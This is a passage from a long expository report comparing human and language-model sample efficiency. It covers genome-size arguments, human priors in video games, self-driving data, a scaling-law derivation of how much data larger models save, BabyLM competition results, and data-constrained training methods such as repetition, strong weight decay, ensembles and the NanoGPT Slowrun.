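Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what pretraining produces. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters and so 2 bits, which makes 0.75 gigabytes and strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his estimate for the current frontier, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 13,000 times as much. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if the genome described nothing else, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses,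 so evolution can't have written the strength of each connection into it individually.

Evolution could still have supplied something short and very useful. Patel suggests that it found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what the brain tries to get better at. Curiosity is a plausible example. AI systems failed at some old video games for years because a player has to explore for a long time before scoring anything. According to the LessWrong essay, Agent57, which gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test. Byrnes doubts that inborn rewards explain much of the gap, according to the same essay.

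If evolution gave people a good learning method, there seems to be little reason to discount that advantage in the comparison, because sample efficiency is meant to measure how good a learner's method is. Evolution found the brain's method through a vast amount of trial and error, much as AI companies use a vast amount of compute on experiments, but neither search is part of what one learner consumes. The size of the genome also suggests that the useful part of what evolution found is short enough for someone to discover and write down. The LessWrong essay is less hopeful about that, because the rewards people inherit came from a very long process of selection, and engineers might have to use compute to produce a substitute.

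### What happens when people lose their prior knowledge

A person who tries a new task also brings everything learned since birth. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this prior knowledge matters. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and opens a door. They then changed how the game looked so that players couldn't use what they already knew, but kept its layout and rules. For each version, they recruited 120 players online and didn't tell them the goal.

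| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Backgrounds that hide which surfaces can hold the player | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
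| All the object cues hidden together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random, died 40 times on average and often said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the slower players were the ones who gave up, 20 minutes understates the effect.

An elevenfold slowdown would not close the gap between people and machines in the same paper. Dubey and colleagues also made a smaller game that an AI agent could solve. People needed about 3,000 actions to solve it with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent, which learned by reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward, needed about 4 million either way, so the change of graphics cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold in this game too, the agent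 would still have needed about 120 times as many actions as they did.

Both numbers come with caveats. Even in the hardest version they played, the players still knew a great deal, including that arrow keys move things and that things fall down. When the researchers made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent dates from 2018, and newer agents learn some Atari games from about two hours of play.

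The experiment can't separate evolution from upbringing either. People have to learn that keys open doors, but two-month-olds already seem to expect objects to hold together. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge that mattered most in their game is also what infants acquire earliest. The agent had a little built-in knowledge too, because its type of network is designed to treat things that look alike as alike. The agent took nearly twice as many steps when visual similarity was hidden, while hiding the other cues made no significant difference.

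Prior knowledge can also make people perform worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her. They missed hidden rewards along the way, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

### Learner drivers and self-driving cars

The driving comparison usually sets a teenager's 20 or 30 hours of practice against the millions or billions of miles that self-driving cars have covered. Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, the car companies have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data.

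His figure depends on which company he means. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, according to the LessWrong essay, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles using the company's supervised driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 7 million hours, or 70 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla's is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo has also trained its driver on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio to several hundred or more. But many of the real miles came from cars in ordinary service, and the companies may not have needed most of them for training.

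So a fairer count shrinks the gap from millions to somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand. The two drivers also differ in skill, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a novice and a taxi service needs drivers who are better than that.

The car's computer is another constraint. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. The LessWrong essay argues that a network this small has to make up for its size with more data, and its author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times more memory than the car has. The 60% is a guess because nobody has tried the experiment, which would settle a good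 part of the argument.

### How much data could a larger model save?

Brain size is one possible explanation for most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and language models. Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain is larger than any language model. It has 100 trillion synapses, while the largest models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters, so it is about twenty times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

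Patel says no. He argues from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, asking how much data an infinitely large model would need to match a given model's loss.

The starting point is a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its training compute. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so for a fixed budget the developer can make the model 1% larger only by using about 1% less data. At the best split, that exchange neither raises nor lowers the loss, which requires

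α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The penalty for limited size is therefore β/α times the penalty for limited data, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

An infinitely large model has no size penalty. Call the amount of data it needs D′. To have the same loss, its data penalty must equal the other model's two penalties combined:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

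The limit doesn't depend on A, B, E or the compute budget, so it is the same for small and large training runs. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, 0.3392 for α and 0.2849 for β, it is 8.5. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is 7.1, and shifting each exponent by its standard error of about 0.02, in either direction, keeps it between 6.4 and 8.0. A separate fit to a different collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), has both exponents at 0.3527 and also gives 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly above these estimates.

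On these numbers, an infinitely large model would need about 200 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. That is a thousand times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate for a person.

The original formula may have the wrong shape, though. It treats model size and data as if they acted independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted it to hundreds of training runs and found that it goes wrong where one is very large and the other very small. They add the two penalties as before but raise the sum to a power k, which they fit to the data:

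L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The power applies to both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and the limit on the saving has the same form but different exponents. Fits of both formulas to two sets of training runs give limits from 2.6 to 14. These are all far below a thousand, so Patel's conclusion holds with either formula.

His argument is weaker for models that are far from compute-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the advice about how to split a training budget, but developers who want a cheap product ignore it. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives it a size penalty of 0.173 and a data penalty of only 0.032, because it has too few parameters for so much text. An infinitely large model could match its loss with about 90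 billion tokens, around 166 times fewer. Much of the apparent gap between people and small commercial models could therefore come from the models' size. Still, 90 billion tokens is about 450 times Patel's figure for a person.

The formula is also least informative about the conditions in which brains learn. A person with 200 million words and 100 trillion synapses has 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs because the formula fitted them badly. Those runs had the least data for their size, at under 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than expected. This may be because size helps even less than the formula predicts when data is that scarce, or because the runs used poor settings, but nobody knows which.

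Equal loss also doesn't mean equal ability. The LessWrong essay points out that language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token, although people were plainly better at many other things. A calculation at equal loss can therefore show that larger models don't need much less data to predict equally well, but not how much data a model needs to reason like an adult.

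It is also unclear how to compare synapses with parameters. In one study the essay describes, it took an artificial network of 5 to 8 layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, so counting each synapse as one parameter might understate the brain's capacity. Byrnes replies that much of a neuron's behaviour may serve no useful function. He compares this to a transistor, which engineers can describe with 22 parameters even though all that matters in a computer is whether it is on or off. He accepts that a brain could in principle be like an enormous language model that learns efficiently because of its size, but thinks it is not, partly because the cortex's circuits look nothing like a Transformer's layers.

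### Which figure could serve as a yardstick?

The most useful human figure for tracking sample efficiency is 100 million words by about age 12. It covers only language, so it avoids the sensory estimates, which differ by a factor of 100 million depending on where someone measures. It is also small enough for a university to train models on, and BabyLM has already given researchers a shared dataset of that size. Patel's estimate of 200 million words is better for comparisons with adults, with Frank's 30 million to 400 million as the range of uncertainty.

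An error of two or three times in the human figure matters little for an early warning, because the warning would come from a change in the gap between models and people. If the amount of text that a model needs to reach a twelve-year-old's command of grammar fell from 10 billion words to 1 billion, the gap would be ten times smaller whichever human figure was right. The test of performance has to stay fixed, however. The ratio of the latest model's training set to the number of words a child hears would rise whenever a company bought more text to train on, and could do so even in a year when someone invented a much better learner.

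Comparing models with children by word count also puts models at a disadvantage, because a child gets 100 million words together with sight, touch and people who answer questions. A model that learned as much from the text alone would have learned more efficiently than the child.

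## How well do language models learn from as many words as a child hears?

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its two main tracks are Strict, which has a limit of 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which has a limit of 10 million. Since the first round in 2023, the best entries have come close to human scores on tests of grammar but do little better than guessing on tests of everyday knowledge.

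### The reading list and the tests

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 corpus for the Strict track with 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million from recorded conversations. The 2023 version was less like what children hear, with only 5% speech to children and 31% film subtitles. Teams can now replace the corpus with their own text if they stay within the word limit.

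The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A supplement uses the same method for dialogue, questions and word knowledge. One set of its items uses groups such as plant, herb and basil to test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true statement about category membership than to a false one.

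EWoK tests world knowledge by changing the context and checking whether this changes what the model rates as plausible. Another test describes objects moving between numbered boxes, then gives the model five descriptions of what one box now contains to choose from. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Unlike in the first two tests, each model first gets extra training on examples of the task, because the organizers' small models scored at chance without it.

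A test called MSGS measures which rule a model learns when two fit its training examples. In one version, the model learns to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on the word "the" or on whether the sentence has an adjective. The model then labels "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", and its answers show which rule it learned. Scores run from −1, for always relying on surface features such as a particular word, to 1, for always relying on grammar.

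### The 2023 winner and Llama 2

The first round drew 162 models from 31 teams. ELC-BERT, a modified Transformer by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both main tracks. Warstadt and colleagues compared the entries with baseline models trained on the same corpus and with Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on about 20,000 times as much text as the Strict limit allows.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
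|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 53% | 62% | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best plain baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 68% | 70% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% | 0.26 |

Trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 on every test except GLUE. The top entry on BLiMP scored only about three points below people. Trained on 10 million words, ELC-BERT also beat the plain baseline trained on ten times as much text on every test except the BLiMP supplement, where it scored one point lower. Its data-efficiency multiplier relative to that baseline was therefore above 10 on three of the four tests.

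The comparison with Llama 2 favours the small models, because Warstadt and colleagues removed every test item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. The filter was reasonable, since nobody can judge a sentence full of unknown words, but a large vocabulary is one of the main things a model gets from trillions of tokens. The small models had another advantage on GLUE, where they were trained on each task while Llama 2 had only the examples in its prompt, but Llama 2 still scored six points higher.

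ELC-BERT was also trained on its text far more times than a child could hear it. It made over 450 passes through the larger corpus and over 2,000 through the smaller one, while the baselines made 20. In a journal paper on the first round, Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human-scale dataset, but not yet in a cognitively plausible way.

### GPT-BERT and its two objectives

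The same two researchers won both tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which combines the training objectives of GPT and BERT models. GPT models learn to predict the next word, while BERT models learn to predict hidden words in a sentence from the text on both sides. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) notes that each objective works better on different tasks, so a mixture might get the benefits of both.

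GPT and BERT training are difficult to combine because a GPT model predicts a word at the position just before it, while a BERT model predicts a hidden word at the position of the gap. GPT-BERT moves the BERT predictions back by one position. Both objectives can then train the same network with the same output format, and the finished model can work as either a GPT or a BERT model.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT with different mixtures of next-word and hidden-word prediction. They compared it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI design that uses only next-word prediction. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tests. A GPT-BERT that spent 94% of its training on next-word prediction scored 60.2 when it could use only the preceding text and 62.0 when it could use text on both sides of a gap. A version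 that spent 94% of its training on hidden words scored highest, at 63.0. The gain over GPT-2 can't be attributed entirely to the mixture, because GPT-BERT also has a different internal design.

In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the Strict track were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-BERT, which had the track's highest language average, had about 120 million parameters. No entry or baseline matched the Llama model on GLUE. World knowledge was weaker still, with a best reported EWoK score of 58.4% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

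Training models to predict hidden words has also worked well in Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) drew 18 teams, and BERT-type models won all three of its tracks.

### Small gains since 2024

Submissions that used more compute tended to score higher in 2024, which favoured well-funded teams. In 2025 the organizers responded by limiting models to about ten passes over their training text, or 1 billion words of reading in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. They still don't limit compute directly, so a team can use a larger model or more computation per word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes this freedom as an advantage for research on limited data.

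No entry in the 2025 Strict track beat GPT-BERT. The winner on language tests, a model that learns by filling in masked text in several steps, scored 58.4 against GPT-BERT's 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 against GPT-BERT's 57.3 by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words again beat GPT-2 trained on 100 million, this time with each model making the same number of passes over its training data. As before, the multiplier was above 10 and the reference model was deliberately simple.

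The top scores in the 2026 round have differed only slightly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list the leading public Strict-Small scores on 8 September. Their own model was first with 42.25, and the best model from another team had 41.80. The score averages seven language tests and two measures of resemblance to people, such as whether human readers slow down at words to which the model assigns low probability. The 2025 averages used a different set of tests and different weights, so the lower 2026 scores don't mean models got worse.

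Across the ten models in that list, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores on a test of everyday physical actions ranged from 36 to 41, and guessing gives 37.5. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the Strict track leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, below ELC-BERT's 85% in 2023. Teams still had more than two months to improve, and they could no longer make hundreds of passes over the training data.

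The leading 2026 entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran the research itself, from reading the literature to designing and analysing experiments. It first trained a model partly on compact restatements of the training text. It then continued training while hiding more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to use information from further back. The second stage raised the score by 0.23 points, a modest gain in sample efficiency. The project may be more significant as an example of automated AI research than for its score.

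A rule change has also made the scores harder to interpret. Since 2026, models in both main tracks can train on text written by a larger model, as long as that text counts towards the word limit. In 2025, only a separate track allowed this, and the larger models permitted there included a version of Llama 3.1. A model can now train on 10 million words and still benefit indirectly from the trillions of words used to train the larger model.

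### Simple text first, pictures and other ideas that failed

Many teams have tried curriculum learning, which starts a model on easy text and moves on to harder text. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it, ranking sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how well another model could predict them. Most found no consistent improvement. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, but the best results again came from new training objectives and model designs.

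The Transmitter describes one exception from 2024. Suchir Salhan and his collaborators changed which words they hid from the model without changing the order of the text. The model first had to predict nouns and verbs, then determiners, conjunctions and adjectives, an order based on theories of how children acquire language. This improved results in several languages.

Speech to children doesn't seem to be especially good training material either. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia in English, French and German, using models trained to predict either the next word or hidden words, and found no consistent benefit for grammar. An earlier study had found that models learned more from speech to children than from the same amount of adult text.

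Adding pictures has failed more clearly. None of the 2024 entries that learned from images and captions beat the organizers' baselines. The only 2025 entry scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the best baseline. The organizers then dropped the separate track. These results are weak evidence about whether sight helps children learn language, because the organizers supplied images that another network had already converted into numbers, and they accept that this may have held the models back.

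### Learning from one child's recordings

Brenden Lake's group, then at New York University, used video from a head camera that a child named Sam wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, the group had 61 hours of video, less than a week of waking life. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people said at the time. One network processed the frames and another the words, and the group trained them to produce similar representations for matching frames and words.

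The researchers then showed the model four frames and asked which one contained a particular object, such as a ball. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also recognized many of the objects in pictures that didn't come from Sam's recordings.

The model learned tens of words, all names of physical objects. It was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room", and the words it did best on were not the ones children learn first. It was also given written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of continuous speech. The study shows that a little everyday experience is enough to link some nouns to objects without built-in knowledge of language, but it doesn't show that children learn this way or that the method would work for verbs and grammar.

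*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes work by Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, which recorded the speech around eight children during their first 1,000 days. The researchers trained a separate model on each child's recordings, played in their original order. The models took about one simulated year to learn to recognize the sounds of English, and then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as children do.

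Models learned far fewer words if they were trained on only part of the recordings or didn't replay each day's recordings at night. At the average rate in the Denver recordings, 1,000 days contain about 13 million words, slightly more than the Strict-Small limit. The models learned to recognize words, which is much simpler than using them in sentences.

### A head start from music

If people are born with useful expectations about language, a model might benefit from something similar. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried to give models such expectations, called structural priors, by training them on other patterned data before any language. They used piano music, protein sequences, sentences from artificial grammars, and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. They then trained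 the models on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Chinese.

The best of these head starts let a model reach the same pretraining loss with about 60% of the tokens, including those from the first stage, which is a multiplier of about 1.7. Even random numbers helped slightly. But the lower loss brought no reliable improvement on the language tests, where scores differed by around one percentage point, though the tests may be too coarse to detect a small benefit. Someone tracking only the multiplier on loss would have recorded a clear gain in sample efficiency without seeing any new ability. Using English Wikipedia for the first stage instead lowered the loss much more than any of the other data did.

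### What grammar scores leave out

In an interview that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Frank says toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". GPT-2 is an old design, and BabyLM's stronger models would probably do somewhat better. High BLiMP scores don't contradict Frank, because BLiMP tests whether a model can choose the better of two sentences, which is easier than producing one.

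Small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to use it to test models, but found that it did not emerge robustly from so little data. They cite research showing that the internal mechanism behind it develops only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Today's assistants and agents depend on in-context learning. No BabyLM round has tested software engineering, long chains of reasoning or tool use, and models that can't follow examples in a prompt would be unlikely to succeed at any of them.

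More text of the same kind might not be enough. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens filtered to match what American schools teach up to fifth grade. Larger models and reinforcement learning improved performance on that material but barely helped with more advanced problems. The models were trained with ordinary methods, so better methods might get further. Still, nobody has shown that a model can learn adult-level reasoning from as many words as a child hears.

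### Would any round have counted as a warning?

The 2023 round comes closest, with a large multiplier, above 10, in the competition's first year. But the organizers had used rough settings for their baselines and expected teams to improve on them, and ELC-BERT was trained on the small corpus for about 100 times as many passes as the baselines were. The improvement was also largest on grammar, where Llama 2 was already close to human scores. Someone who sounded an alarm would have had no reason to expect the improvement to make larger models much more capable.

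No later round gives better evidence of a jump in sample efficiency. In 2024, extra compute explained part of the success. In 2025, the Strict entries scored below the previous winner, and the Strict-Small gain was one point. The tests and rules also changed, so the results from 2023 to 2026 can't be plotted as a single trend.

A BabyLM round without a breakthrough is not much reassurance either, because a company with a much better learner would have no reason to enter. Every team in the 2023 round came from a university or an independent research institute. BabyLM would be more useful as an alarm if its organizers kept the same tests and rules and reran the old winners each year. The result to watch for would be a model trained on 100 million words, without help from a larger model, that could follow examples in a prompt or score well above chance on physical common sense.

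## How far does extra compute stretch a small dataset?

BabyLM's first winner went through its smaller corpus over 2,000 times, so extra compute was part of its success. Other researchers have tested how much models can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is almost unlimited. By June 2026, their best result was a group of models that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a simple reference method learns from 1.3 billion. Most of the techniques behind it are old: repeating the text, discouraging memorization and averaging the predictions of many models.

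### Reading the same text again

Developers used to train most large language models on a single pass through their training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested repetition on more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on one pass through 178 billion different tokens. The rule of thumb that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text comes from this work.

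Later passes are worth less. The paper converts repeated text into an equally useful amount of new text, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, R* is a fitted constant of about 15, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated data. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7 times U in new text, and 16 passes (R = 15) are worth about 10.5 times U. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however large R becomes, so 100 million distinct tokens could never be worth more than 1.6 billion new ones.

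Too many passes over the same text make a model worse, and this formula can't represent that effect. The model overfits, meaning it learns accidents of its training text, such as the exact wording of one web page, along with patterns that also occur elsewhere. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text starts to rise. Larger models overfit sooner because they have more room to store such details.

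The safe number of passes over a dataset depends on the model's size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same text and found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A second pass helped 87% to 102% as much as new text at every training budget they tried. After that, the penalty for repetition depended mainly on the number of repeats multiplied by the number of parameters per distinct token. Doubling the model's size on the same text therefore does about as much harm as doubling the repeats, but doubling the model and the text together does almost none.

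The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the text several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over the whole run. But they used only one training recipe, and a recipe designed to prevent overfitting can get more out of each token.

### Bigger models that memorize less

Kim and colleagues looked for such a recipe, using 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

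The most important change was to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero, so a detail that appears once has little lasting effect. Developers often set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for Kim and colleagues' largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With this setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

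Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models differed only in their random starting points and the order in which they saw the text. Each model memorizes different chance details of the text, and averaging weakens these while keeping what the models agree on. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the researchers estimate for a single model of unlimited size. In the best ensembles, each model overfitted slightly, having trained with twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model.

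Since compute was not supposed to be a constraint, they compared recipes by the loss each would approach with unlimited compute. For single models with strong weight decay, the fitted curve was

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. As N grows, the first term vanishes and the loss approaches 3.43. The best result with the usual settings was 3.75, and an unlimited number of unlimited models would reach 3.17.

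The multiplier of 5.17 comes from that last estimate, 3.17, so no one has trained a model that achieves it. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each and a multiplier of 3.75. Their estimated limits for single models varied by up to 0.02 across random seeds. An error of that size in the 3.17 estimate would change the multiplier by about 7%. A larger risk is that the curves, each fitted to only a few points, have the wrong shape far beyond the models tested.

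An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single member. Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", avoids most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, to generate new text. They then trained one model of the same size as each member on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without a teacher. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that single model, at an eighth of the ensemble's size.

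Even with a single model as its teacher, a student model of the same size could outperform the teacher. The student was trained on no outside text, so the teacher helped it learn more from the tokens both already had.

### A 17.5-fold saving in mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a model that Meta had already trained extensively, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion, and averaged its scores on three mathematics tests.

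| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble did slightly better than a model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues report as a 17.5-fold saving in data. About half of the improvement over the usual settings came from repeated passes and smaller batches, which update the model after fewer tokens. The full-collection model used neither, so the 17.5-fold figure partly reflects a poorly tuned baseline. On the hardest of the three tests, the two scores were almost equal, at 23.5% and 23.4%. The abstract of a later version of the paper leaves this result out.

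### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the AI research company Q Labs began *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest to see how much a model can learn from 100 million tokens of web text. The name comes from "speedruns", in which contestants train a small model as fast as possible. In Slowrun the lowest loss on unseen text wins, and an entry in the main track may use up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week.

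Q Labs announced a data-efficiency multiplier of 2.4 at the start, then 5.5, and then 10 on 19 March. These figures may not all use the same reference, because the first entry scores 3.9 on the nanochat curve that Mandal and colleagues published later. The table uses that curve to convert each entry's loss into a multiplier. A chip-hour is one H100 running for an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Chip-hours | Multiplier |
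|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 4 March | Changes to the network's design | 3.185 | 57 | 6.4 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0 |
| 13 March | Ten models, some layers used repeatedly | 3.089 | 309 | 8.9 |
| 19 March | Larger models, more repeated layers | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
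| 31 March | Twenty models, a different way of averaging | 3.024 | 1,470 | 11.0 |
| 23 April | More models, prediction of several tokens ahead | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

Using a layer repeatedly means sending the data through the same part of the network several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Contestants at first averaged the models' raw scores for each possible next token, and later converted the scores into probabilities before averaging.

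From the first entry to the April record, compute rose about 350-fold while the multiplier roughly tripled. Q Labs prices the first entry at about $12, so at the same rate the April record would cost around $4,000. That is cheap for an experiment but enormous for so little text. One ordinary pass over the text takes about 30 seconds on eight chips, and the record used roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

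Some of the gain required fewer chips. In a separate track that limits training to one hour on eight chips, contestants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. That raised the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1, although the runs were only about 12 minutes longer. The improvement came from many small changes, such as shuffling the text before every pass and averaging a model's parameters over the last part of training.

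Mandal and colleagues then found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They saved a copy of one model every two passes through the data and raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, after each copy so that the next one would differ. They also trained each new copy to match the predictions of the one before it. Without that step, their multiplier would have been 10.8 instead of 12.0. When they kept only eight copies, their selection included just two of the eight with the lowest loss, because weaker copies often offset each other's errors.

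With 56 passes over the text, this method matched an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. In June, their largest run, with 480 copies and 960 passes, reached a multiplier of 12.9 on loss, the highest in the contest up to then, and 16 on average accuracy in three question-answering tests. But going from 256 to 960 passes had raised the multiplier on loss only from 12.0 to 12.9.

Q Labs suggested that a multiplier of 100 might be feasible by the end of 2026, which is almost eight times the June result. Contestants raised the multiplier from 5.2 to 10 in three weeks, then added less than 3 over the next three months. A multiplier of 100 would require matching what nanochat achieves with 10 billion tokens, but the published reference curve ends at 2 billion.

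Q Labs' later work has also addressed how to spend a limited compute budget. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show that an earlier recipe gets worse beyond about 10^19 operations on 100 million tokens. It keeps weight decay fixed, although the best value changes with scale:

weight decay ∝ U^−0.870 × N^0.398 × R^0.660

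U is again the number of distinct tokens and N the number of parameters, but R here counts all passes, including the first. If the amount of text grows tenfold while the model and number of passes stay the same, the best weight decay falls to about a seventh of its previous strength. Baron and colleagues adjusted these settings and added ensembles, lowering the loss from 3.35, the best result with the earlier recipe, to under 3.20 with 10^20 operations. Their experiments used 25 to 400 million tokens.

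The Slowrun's multiplier of 12.9 and Kim and colleagues' 3.75 are not directly comparable, because the Slowrun's baseline, nanochat, trains on its text only once, while Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text. Compared with the Slowrun's own first entry, which also repeated the text and used strong weight decay, the June result has a multiplier of about 3.3.

### Does any data go uncounted?

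A data-efficiency multiplier can look impressive because some of the data isn't counted. A student model may have learned from a teacher trained on far more text, or the training set may contain carefully prepared answers. Researchers can also reuse settings that someone else found using a larger dataset.

In the Slowrun and in Kim and colleagues' experiments on web text, every teacher learned from the same tokens as its student, so no extra data came in through the teachers. Mandal and colleagues used about 132,000 extra tokens, equal to only 0.13% of the training text, to decide how much weight each copy should get. Slowrun entries also use GPT-2's list of tokens, which OpenAI compiled from a much larger collection of web pages, but this probably helps only slightly.

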